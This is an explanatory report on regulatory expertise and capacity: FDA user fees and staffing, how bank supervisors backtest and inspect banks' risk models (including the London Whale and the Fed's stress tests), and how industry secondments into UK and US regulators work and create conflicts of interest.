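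Delay also harms patients if a drug works. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues tried to measure both effects in years of life, also in 2008. They estimated that faster access under PDUFA had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years. They put the extreme upper limit of the harm at about 56,000 years lost, based on drugs that companies had submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons.

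On those figures, the benefit clearly outweighed the harm. But the estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale, including those with new black-box warnings, which Carpenter counted. Those drugs would have to have caused the loss of at least another 84,000 years of life to cancel out even the lowest estimate of the benefit. This is possible, since a popular drug may have millions of users, but neither Carpenter's study nor Olson's shows harm on that scale. The benefit is also uncertain, because it depends on how much the new drugs were worth to patients.

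So PDUFA probably did more good than harm, though its deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Carpenter and his colleagues argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would be just as efficient without the added risk, according to Psychiatric Times.

A separate complaint is that the FDA now asks for less evidence. Darrow and colleagues found that the share of approvals based on at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to prove that a drug works, fell from 80.6% in 1995 to 1997 to 52.8% in 2015 to 2017. Darrow saw "a gradual erosion of the evidence that's required for FDA approval", Advisory Board reports. However, the median number of patients studied per drug hardly changed. It is also hard to attribute the drop in trials to fees, because over the same decades Congress and the FDA created faster routes for serious diseases, and drugs for rare diseases grew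 to 41% of approvals. Two large trials may be impossible when a disease has only a few hundred patients.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 posts at the FDA, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a cardiology article. The FDA's parent department had promised to spare drug reviewers.

The agency's own figures for the year to September 2025 suggest that drug review largely kept its staff, at least on paper. The equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff worked on it, up from 5,001 the year before. The Office of New Drugs, which includes most of the physicians, shrank by less than 2%, and the office with the drug statisticians and clinical pharmacologists grew a little. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug and device regulation, reports that in February 2026 drug companies' negotiators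 asked why payroll spending from fees had gone up in a year of layoffs.

The way the FDA counts staff may be part of the explanation. Its totals measure paid hours, including approved leave, so they may still count someone who spent the summer on paid leave before losing her job. A new recruit also counts the same as a reviewer with 20 years' experience.

Hiring fell much more sharply. Under the current agreement, the FDA promised to add 352 posts over five years. It filled 100 of these in fiscal 2024 but only 24 in fiscal 2025, and vacancies rose from 38 to 58. The FDA had enough money to hire, ending the year with $414 million in unspent fees, $117 million more than it started with. It also had special pay powers. As at the SEC, the money and pay powers did little to help hiring while the government wanted fewer employees.

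Reviews had not obviously slowed by September 2025. Median approval times were about the same as the year before, and the FDA was meeting eight of its ten main review goals for applications received in 2025, after meeting all ten for 2024. Some companies still faced long delays. Stealth BioTherapeutics waited 15.5 months for a first decision on elamipretide, a drug for a rare disease, and such missed deadlines can be very costly for a small company. But many reviews finished in 2025 had started before the layoffs, so these figures could not yet capture the full effect. They also don't measure whether reviewers with less support were catching fewer problems.

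### Renewal in 2027

The current program expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA cannot collect new fees after that unless Congress renews it. In August 2026, the agency published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 and took comments until October 16. It must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027.

The draft includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If reviewers can use it when a safety question comes up late, it would partly meet Carpenter's objection. The FDA would also have to publish quarterly updates on hiring and on rebuilding the review staff, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*.

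Both main industry groups support the agreement, which they had a large part in writing. The law requires the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly during the negotiations, but these groups do not negotiate the terms. The FDA must also publish minutes of its meetings with the industry. The FDA says the talks cover resources and procedures, not policy. Resources and procedures can be hard to separate from policy, since the time a reviewer gets to examine a drug affects what she finds.

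Congress seems likely to renew the fee program, as it has six times already. A senior FDA official said that the results of the 2026 midterm elections would probably not affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. A lapse would hurt everyone involved. The FDA's reserve at the end of September 2025 would have covered only about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded work.

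## How do bank supervisors check models they could not have built?

A large bank may run thousands of models and revise many of them every year. Its supervisors cannot redo all those calculations the way an FDA statistician can redo the analysis of a drug trial, and few of them have built a trading model. They have instead relied on checks that take less work, such as comparing a model's forecasts with what happened, sending economists to question the people who built it, and running simpler models of their own.

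### Value-at-risk

Most trading desks measure their risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an amount that losses on a set of positions should rarely exceed. A bank that reports a 99% one-day VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100.

Banks often calculate VaR by applying the price changes from each of the past 500 trading days to the positions the desk holds today. They then rank the resulting gains and losses. Five days are 1% of 500, so the fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR.

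VaR depends heavily on which 500 days the bank uses. If markets were calm throughout, even the fifth-worst loss will be small. VaR also doesn't measure how bad losses could be on the remaining 1% of days. Two desks can have the same VaR of $10 million even if one would lose $12 million on a terrible day and the other $500 million.

Despite these weaknesses, supervisors let banks use VaR to set their own capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, published its market risk amendment in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997. A bank could apply fixed percentages set by the Committee or, with its supervisor's permission, use an internal model. The model had to estimate the 99% VaR over ten days from at least a year of data. The bank also needed a risk control unit independent of its traders. It had to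 use the model in its everyday risk management, which made it harder to give the supervisor a separate model with lower risk estimates.

The bank then held capital equal to the larger of two numbers: the previous day's VaR, or the average VaR over the past 60 trading days times a multiplier of at least three. If the one-day VaR was steady at $10 million, the bank could multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR of about $32 million. Tripling that gives a capital requirement of about $95 million.

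The multiplier protects against errors that nobody has found. A supervisor who suspects that all VaR models miss something can require banks to hold capital equal to three times their VaR estimates without knowing what is wrong with any of the models.

### A year of forecasts

The Committee's companion paper on backtesting, also from January 1996, set out how to raise the multiplier for a bank with a poor record. The bank compares each day's result with the one-day VaR it forecast, over about 250 trading days. Each day it loses more than the VaR counts as an "exception". A correct 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions a year.

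The actual number of exceptions varies by chance. If *p* is the true probability of an exception and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The table uses this formula to compare a sound model with one that produces twice as many exceptions as it should. The capital column continues the example of a $10 million VaR.

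| Exceptions in 250 days | Basel zone | Multiplier | Capital | Chance if true rate is 1% | Chance if true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $95 million | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $108 million | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $111 million | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $115 million | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $119 million | 0.3% | 6.5% |
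| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $122 million | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $126 million | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Five or more exceptions trigger scrutiny. In any year, a sound model has about an 11% chance of reaching that threshold. The bad model has about a 44% chance of staying below it, and only a 3% chance of reaching the red zone.

This is why the Committee left supervisors some discretion in the yellow zone. A bank can argue that it was unlucky, or that its traders changed their positions during the day, and the supervisor can decide not to raise the multiplier. The Committee told supervisors to presume that a model in the red zone was faulty and to raise the multiplier automatically.

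More data would help. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, a sound model should produce ten exceptions on average and the bad one 20. If supervisors flagged any model with 15 or more, they would wrongly flag the sound one about 8% of the time and pass the bad one about 10% of the time. But few trading desks keep the same model and the same kinds of positions for four years, so the older data would often describe a model or positions the desk no longer has.

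The penalties are also mild. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports VaR 12% too low will have exceptions on about 2% of days. Its average multiplier rises from about 3.05 to 3.32, but it applies that multiplier to the understated VaR, so it holds about 4% less capital than if it had reported honestly. This is true even if its supervisor imposes every increase in full.

Backtesting appeals to supervisors because it requires only two numbers a day and no understanding of the model. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien took the idea further in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), a study of six large US banks. They built a simple statistical model for each bank using only its past trading profits and losses, not its positions. These models forecast risk at least as well as the banks' own elaborate ones and were better at following changes in volatility.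 An outsider can therefore sometimes produce a useful rival forecast without understanding how the bank made its own.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also found that most of these banks had overstated their risk in the late 1990s. But when losses did exceed VaR, they sometimes far exceeded it and tended to come close together. A formula that treats each day as independent doesn't account for this clustering, and the Basel count gives a tiny breach the same weight as an enormous one.

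After the 2008 crisis, the Committee made banks add a second VaR based on a period of severe stress. It later decided to replace VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but kept the 250-day count of VaR exceptions as a check. US agencies have not finished their version of the later reforms. In October 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said they were still considering public comments, according to the Atlantic Council's *Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman on modernizing financial regulation* (2026).

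### The economists who join the examiners

A backtest can show that something is wrong with a model, but finding the fault takes someone who can follow the mathematics. The OCC set up a specialist unit for this, the Risk Analysis Division. The OCC's *Key Leader Biographies* describes the division's staff as quantitative experts who each specialize in one of about a dozen lines of business. They advise the generalist examiners and join them on site when a bank's models need closer review.

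On a visit to check a bank's model, an economist typically reads the bank's description of the model and its internal review, then questions the people who built it. She may ask why they left out a year of data, or have them rerun the model with a different assumption. She does not need to build a replacement. The examiners use her findings to decide what to require of the bank.

Specialists at a supervisory agency also have an advantage over a bank's staff, because they see how several competitors handle the same problem. An economist who has reviewed credit-card models at six banks will notice when the seventh assumes unusually few defaults, even if she could not have built any of the seven. In 2013 the Basel Committee made a more formal comparison by giving banks in several countries the same imaginary trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the highest capital figure was more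 than twice the lowest. Supervisors could not tell from the comparison which bank was right, but they could use it to decide where to start asking questions.

The OCC tries to keep its specialists' skills current through research. The OCC's *Supervision Risk and Analysis* explains that the agency's economists evaluate the methods banks use and publish most of their work in peer-reviewed journals. This research gives them some of the hands-on practice that examiners lack. It probably also makes the job more attractive to people with doctorates, whom the OCC can also pay above ordinary federal rates. The economists do not need trading experience. Mike Carhill, who became the division's director in 2003, had a doctorate in monetary theory and had studied interest-rate risk at the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta.

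The division no longer has its old name, and by 2025 a unit called Economics & Risk Analysis was producing the OCC's technical reviews of how banks manage their models.

### Guidance on validation

Even with specialists, supervisors can examine only a small fraction of a bank's models. So they have tried to make banks check their own models, and have examined how well the banks do it.

Bank supervisors asked for little at first. The OCC's *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives* (1997), a handbook for examiners, called for a risk control unit with enough independence and expertise to challenge the traders. It also called for pay that did not depend on the business the unit monitored. On models, it suggested only that auditors "might ensure that risk measurement models, including algorithms, are properly validated".

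In May 2000 the OCC issued a bulletin on model validation, OCC 2000-16. It asked banks to have someone other than the developer review each model, to document models clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with them to follow, and to keep checking them once they were in use. The reviewer was to examine the input data, the calculation and the resulting reports, since even a correct formula gives unreliable results if the prices entered are wrong.

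The OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced this in April 2011 with much broader guidance (OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and Federal Reserve SR 11-7). It covered how banks develop, use and govern models as well as how they validate them. Validators were to judge whether the theory behind a model made sense, monitor whether it kept working as markets and products changed, and compare its output with actual outcomes. The guidance also introduced "effective challenge", which is critical review by independent experts. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

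On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance that they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve attributed the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new guidance keeps effective challenge as good practice, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

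There was a case for loosening the old guidance. It applied broad language to banks of very different sizes, and a bank could spend heavily on validation reports for models that hardly mattered. The OCC had already had to explain that small banks did not need to validate every model every year.

But if a large bank barely validates an important model, an examiner can no longer object simply because the bank ignored the guidance. She has to show that it broke a binding rule or acted unsafely, which takes longer and requires more expertise. Some binding rules remain, such as the requirement that banks backtest the internal models they use for trading capital.

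The 2026 guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for information about how banks use them. Until the agencies issue further guidance, banks' newest and least familiar models have no model risk guidance of their own.

### How banks used their discretion

An internal model lets a bank's staff choose assumptions that affect how much capital the bank needs. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng tested whether banks took advantage of this in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They compared banks' reported VaR with their later trading losses, and found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the financial system was under stress.

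Turbulent markets could cause part of this pattern without any dishonesty, because they reduce a bank's equity and also produce surprising losses. Begley and his colleagues tried to separate this effect from deliberate under-reporting by using the steps in the Basel multiplier, which make under-reporting more rewarding for some banks than for others in the same market. They still found evidence of deliberate under-reporting. This fits the caution that Berkowitz and O'Brien found in the 1990s, since a bank with plenty of capital gains little from under-reporting its VaR.

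*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found similar behaviour in lending. From 2007, German banks could use internal models to set the capital they held against loans. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems at the same bank. The models predicted default rates that were about half to one percentage point too low. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, yet the banks held less capital against them.

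The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the models implied. That makes the models' low risk estimates hard to explain as an honest forecasting mistake.

Supervisors have much more trouble catching this in credit models than in trading models. The Basel formula for loans aims to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, so losses that exceed the estimate should be too rare to test a model against. Supervisors can instead compare predicted and actual defaults, as Behn and his colleagues did, but a few years with low defaults can make almost any credit model look accurate.

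### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The trades were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

In January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed its VaR over its own limit and the bank's VaR over the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new VaR model. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breaches. The traders kept adding to their positions.

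JPMorgan's internal investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the result, which made the market look less volatile than it was and lowered the VaR. The bank's model reviewers had noticed the manual process and approved the model anyway. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model, and its published figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR nearly doubled, from $67 million to $129 million.

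JPMorgan approved the new model and switched to it less than a year after SR 11-7 came out. The bank's independent review group reviewed the model, which the business badly wanted, but did not stop it. Any system that relies on the firm to challenge itself has this weakness.

The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank and specialists it could call on. According to the Senate report, the bank had disclosed the limit breaches and the new model in its routine reports to the OCC, but OCC staff did not follow up. They did not need advanced mathematics to see a problem. The desk had broken its limit, and days later a new model halved its measured risk. An examiner could have asked to see both models run side by side on the same positions, but nobody did, so the OCC missed the warning.

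### The Federal Reserve's own models

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve began to rely less on banks' models and to build its own. For its annual stress test, large banks send it detailed data on their loans and trading positions. Its economists invent a severe recession, setting unemployment, house prices and share prices for each quarter. They then use the Fed's own models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The projected fall in a bank's capital helps determine how much capital the bank must hold.

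The Federal Reserve applies the same models to every large bank, so a bank cannot reduce its capital requirement by choosing optimistic assumptions. But the models are simpler than the banks' own and can be wrong about a bank with an unusual business. A mistake in them affects every large bank at once.

For years the Federal Reserve described its models only in general terms, so that banks could not tailor their business to them. For example, if a model treated two kinds of property loan as equally risky when one was riskier, a bank that knew this could make more of the riskier loans and charge higher interest without holding extra capital. The banks replied that they could not plan for or contest a requirement calculated in secret. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024.

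In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress test models for the first time. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported critics' fears that this would invite gaming. The Board approved the final changes six to one on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's capital requirement on the average of two years' results.

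The Federal Reserve estimates that its stress-test reforms will make banks' capital requirements vary about 50% less from year to year, with little change in their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Wallstreetcn). The dissenting governor, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the pressure group Better Markets, wanted supervisors to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

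At the Atlantic Council, an interviewer asked Bowman whether banks would adjust to a test they knew in advance. She said she was not worried, and that capital requirements should go through public comment. Supervisors would also work with banks on the banks' own stress tests, to learn what the banks found most stressful. That could reveal risks the public models miss, though it brings back some of the dependence on banks' judgement that the Federal Reserve's models were meant to reduce.

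An earlier public test gives some support to the critics. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, had published its stress test in full as a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Publication alone did not cause this, but officials find it easier to leave a model alone when they can change it only through a public procedure. The Federal Reserve's yearly comment period gives it a regular occasion to make changes, if it has the staff.

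### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) let banks keep using their internal models but inspected them. After taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it found that national authorities had approved models under differing standards. From 2017 to 2019, the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks for its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which covered models of credit, market and counterparty risk.

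The ECB first wrote a common guide to how it interpreted the rules, then gave its inspectors standard methods. Inspection teams combined staff from the ECB and national supervisors with outside consultants. A central group compared their findings so that similar weaknesses would have similar consequences for banks in different countries.

The inspectors found more than 5,000 shortcomings. In 2021, the ECB estimated that the review had raised risk-weighted assets, the measure of risk on which banks' capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. This lowered the banks' main capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

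Some of the 12% came from models that lacked good data or followed a national supervisor's looser reading of the law, rather than from banks gaming the rules. Still, the review changed how much capital banks had to hold, and it is some of the best evidence that public inspectors can find serious faults in models they did not build. The review required several years, hundreds of people and the power to limit a model's use until the bank fixed it.

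In 2017 the Basel Committee added a cruder protection, which limits how much any internal model can reduce the capital a bank must hold. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank's risk-weighted assets under internal models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method.

### Cuts in supervision

All these checks need experienced staff, and US bank supervisors now have fewer. In October 2025 Bowman told the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation division that it would shrink from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. She hoped to do this mainly through attrition, retirements and payments to people who left voluntarily. The division's director and two of his deputies had already left that year.

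The 12 regional Reserve Banks, not the division in Washington, employ most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, so the plan did not mean cutting 30% of examiners. But the division sets policy for the whole system and plays a central role in the stress test.

Bowman wanted fewer layers of management. She wanted supervisors to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedural errors, and to rely more on examinations by a bank's primary regulator. For national banks that is the OCC, which expected to lose a fifth of its own staff.

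Barr, Bowman's predecessor, argued that the cuts would make supervisors slower to act on risks. He said their capacity had taken nearly a decade to build, according to AFP's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Former regulators told Central Banking that the staff losses could make the division less efficient, the opposite of what Bowman intended (*Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*).

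The reorganization took effect on July 12, 2026, and put the stress-testing staff in one group with policy research and bank merger review, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In October, Bowman announced a second change that divides supervision into five regions. She also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026).

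The FDIC's 2026 budget has 5,386 positions, 1,337 fewer than it first approved for 2025. Banking Dive reports that about 1,009 of the cut positions were for staff other than examiners. The FDIC says it can still do its core work, and many of those jobs may have little to do with judging banks. But the people who check models are often economists, so a regulator can protect its examiners and still lose the specialists they call when they don't understand a model.

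## How do industry secondments into financial regulators work?

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists can borrow them on secondment from banks, law firms or accountancy firms. Secondees bring up-to-date knowledge, and the regulator does not have to match their industry salaries long term. But they expect to return to firms that may gain or lose from the regulator's decisions.

### The terms of a posting

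Suppose a UK regulator needs someone who understands how banks value complicated derivatives, and an accountancy firm agrees to lend it a senior manager.

A secondee usually remains the firm's employee while the regulator directs her daily work. Under terms the UK government described in June 2013, each secondee to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, signs an agreement with both the Treasury and her permanent employer. She promises to take care with the information she sees and not to pass confidential information to outsiders, except in limited cases, such as when the law requires it. She must tell her managers immediately if a possible conflict of interest arises. A breach can lead to disciplinary action and sometimes to civil or criminal proceedings.

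The regulator and the firm also have to agree on who pays the secondee. The regulator may refund all or part of the firm's costs, or the firm may lend her for nothing. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, paid nearly £500,000 for 32 secondees in one year, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA pay half a million pounds for firms’ secondees* (2010). That is about £15,000 each, far less than a City lawyer earns in a year, so either the postings were short or the firms bore much of the cost. Subsidised secondees save the regulator money, but a firm that lends staff at its own expense presumably expects some benefit, and it can stop lending them.

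Senior postings often last two years. Others last six months or a year, or just long enough to finish one project.

Schemes differ most in what secondees may decide. At the Treasury, secondees advise, while ministers make the decisions on tax. Some other bodies give secondees the same work as their permanent staff.

At the end of the posting, the secondee returns to the firm with what she has learned. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, told Insurance Age that it did not intend to stop secondees from drawing on their time there. Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with 'Big Four' accountants* (2015) reports that secondees may tell their firms about the FCA's policies and practices in general terms, as long as they do not reveal confidential details of its internal workings.

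### Postings to industry and between public bodies

Regulators also send their own staff to firms. An official who spends a year at a bank can see how its staff use a risk model in practice, and she should bring that knowledge back because she keeps her job at the regulator. She may also adopt the bank's views, which is the mechanism behind Kwak's cultural capture, or decide that she would rather work at the bank.

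Exchanges between public bodies avoid most of these conflicts because neither employer profits from the outcome. The Bank of England, for example, lent its executive director for supervising international banks to the FCA and expected her back the following year (Financial Reporter, *BoE Executive Director seconded to FCA*). Under the UK Competition Network's *Secondment Principles* (2017), Britain's competition regulators can borrow staff from one another, such as an investigator for a single dawn raid or an economist for a whole case. The lender can ask for the person's full costs, and can offer advice or training instead if it can't spare anyone.

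These exchanges help when another public body already has the skill. They can't supply knowledge that exists only in the industry.

### Britain's financial regulators

The FSA had about 50 secondments by its first annual meeting, where its chairman, Howard Davis, said he wanted large firms to lend more people. The regulator had still not worked out how to protect market-sensitive information, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA secondments boost staffing levels*.

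The 32 secondees in the 2010 figures came from the accountancy firms KPMG, Ernst & Young and PwC, the law firms Herbert Smith and Clifford Chance, and the bank Standard Chartered. In 2014, the FCA took 25 people from the "Big Four" accountancy firms (those three and Deloitte) and sent five of its own staff to them. The FCA denied that this created a conflict of interest.

The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces Britain's rules on company takeovers, relies much more heavily on secondees. Its full-time executive, which interprets and enforces the rules day to day, consists largely of people on loan from City institutions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Guide to UK Takeovers*. The secretary is typically a law firm partner who serves for two years. In 2017 a Clifford Chance partner replaced one from Addleshaw Goddard, and the executive also had secondees from Travers Smith and Skadden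 (*Clifford Chance partner named new secretary of Takeover Panel*, 2017). A Slaughter and May partner later became secretary (Financial News, *Slaughter and May partner Sumanasuriya to join Takeover Panel as secretary*).

The Panel has some advantages over a bank supervisor. Bidders and targets are usually on opposite sides, so each has a reason to complain if a decision favours the other. A law firm may also act for a bidder one month and a target the next, which makes it harder for a secondee to know which reading of a rule would suit her firm. Banks, by contrast, all gain if their supervisor lets them hold less capital.

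### The accountants who advised on tax law

The best-documented dispute over secondees is about tax. Accountancy firms lent staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax rules, and also sold clients advice on how to use those rules.

In January 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned the heads of tax at the Big Four accounting firms. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, said a KPMG employee had been the Treasury's lead policy adviser on tax and innovation. His work had included the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate. Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support* reported that he had since returned to KPMG, on a team that did patent box work. The Independent reported that Hodge also said a KPMG sales brochure named him.

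The committee published its report in April. The Big Four employed about 250 specialists in transfer pricing, which concerns the prices that parts of a multinational company charge each other, while the tax authority, HMRC, had 65. The government had a gap to fill, but the committee thought secondments were a bad way to fill it. "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching," Hodge said in UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013). She wanted a code of conduct to ban the practice, but the committee formally recommended only that the code set out how to manage conflicts of interest.

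KPMG's head of tax, Jane McCormick, replied that secondees did not write legislation or make policy. She said the patent box was meant to attract business to Britain and KPMG helped clients use it for that purpose. Deloitte said its secondees had always reported to experienced officials, and PwC said it gave technical advice only when asked. A Treasury spokesperson called it "totally absurd" to suggest that the government shouldn't work with business, according to Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*. HMRC's director-general of business tax, Jim Harra, said there were very few secondees and senior officials directed them closely. He added, "Clearly, they do go back out with some expertise." HMRC did not object to firms then advising clients to use a law as Parliament intended.

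The secondee denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*. In June the government rejected the proposed code and said its existing agreements with secondees already managed the conflicts.

Figures released two years later showed that the Big Four had lent the Treasury eight people between 2012 and 2014, three each from Deloitte and PwC and one each from KPMG and EY. Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) took these small numbers as evidence against the committee's claims. But the total matters less than what each person worked on, because one adviser can greatly influence a technical rule that few officials understand.

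None of these accounts includes evidence that the KPMG secondee put a loophole in the law, so the case falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But by its own account, KPMG gained a commercial advantage. McCormick said that secondees' understanding of what Parliament intended and how the rules would apply left the firm well placed to help its clients. A small firm with nobody at the Treasury could not claim this advantage. A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove it, because a former secondee can advise clients using only the published law and his understanding of why officials wrote it that way.

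### The limits in US law

US regulators would find it hard to copy the British schemes. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some non-profits, and share the cost of their pay. But it excludes for-profit companies, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing AI specialists into government during a crisis.

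US criminal law also restricts secondments. Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a federal employee generally may not take part in a matter that would affect her own finances or those of an organisation that employs her. Such a matter can be a rule for a whole industry as well as a decision about one firm. Section 209 generally forbids an outside employer from paying her for her government work. A bank therefore can't simply lend an analyst to its regulator and keep paying her, although agencies can waive section 208 in some cases and Congress has made exceptions for particular programs.

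The SEC avoids these limits by requiring fellows to leave their firms. Its Professional Accounting Fellows work in the office that advises the agency on accounting and auditing. The program began in 1972, and fellowships last two years (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). The SEC employs the fellows, who must end all employment with their old firms before they start (SEC, *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program*, 2022). They do the same work as permanent staff, including helping with new rules, but must stay out of all matters related to their former employers.

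In one intake, the SEC's three new accounting fellows were senior managers from BDO Seidman, Grant Thornton and PwC, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Chief Accountant Adds Three Accounting Fellows*. Applicants write an essay of eight to ten pages on a current accounting problem, then defend it before the SEC's staff and other applicants. This lets the SEC test candidates' expertise itself instead of taking whomever a firm can spare.

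This is not strictly a secondment, because a fellow has no right to return to her old firm. A promise to take her back would also fall under section 208, which covers arrangements for future jobs. She may still expect the firm to want her back, and she is probably more valuable to it after the fellowship. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, started a similar two-year fellowship in March 2026. Its fellows also join as full-time employees, according to PLI's *PCAOB Creates Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program* (2026).

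Requiring fellows to leave their employers makes them more independent but must put off some good candidates, who would have to give up a secure job for two years. The problem is worse for people whose pay includes shares or stock options. The Institute for Law & AI notes that selling these for a short posting is unappealing, and that restrictions on later work may last long after the posting ends. Agencies can instead hire people from companies as temporary experts or consultants, but these recruits are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A hiring allows a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost with the person's employer. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months.

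### What the safeguards miss

Recusal is the most common protection against conflicts of interest. A secondee steps aside when a matter involves her own firm, so she can't approve its model or go easy on its mistakes. Barring her from her firm's files is stricter, because her managers withhold them and don't have to rely on her to notice a conflict.

Neither measure stops her from learning about her firm's competitors. A secondee from one bank may read how a rival values its derivatives, and that knowledge could be worth more to her employer than lenient treatment. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to pass this on, but she can't forget it, and nobody can easily tell whether it influences her later work.

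Recusal is also awkward for accountants and lawyers, whose firms have hundreds of clients. A secondee recused only from matters involving their own firm may still work on the case of a client that pays the firm millions of pounds a year. Extending recusal to every client may leave a Big Four secondee with little to do at a financial regulator. Recusal would not have applied to the patent box case unless it extended to general rules, as it can under section 208.

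A cooling-off period limits what people do after they leave. Barring a secondee from returning to her firm would defeat the purpose of a secondment, but a cooling-off period could bar her for a year or two from advising clients on rules she helped write. This would reduce the advantage KPMG gained. It would also make firms less willing to lend people, and some tax advisers already resented the committee's criticism. Mike Truman, the editor of Taxation, suggested that if the government did not want advisers' unpaid help, they would gladly find better-paid work.

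US cooling-off rules mostly restrict former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf. A person who had helped write a general tax rule could usually advise clients on it behind the scenes the day after leaving government.

British regulators have often had no such rules. A 2016 review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics adviser, covered more than 70 regulators and found that fewer than a third had a policy on staff who left for firms they had regulated (Dunton, 2016, *Public standards watchdog says regulators must do more to tackle "revolving door" fears*). The committee's *Regulators and the revolving door* (2017) reports that the government's rules on outside appointments do not apply to many regulators' staff, because those staff are not civil servants, and that secondments were becoming more common.

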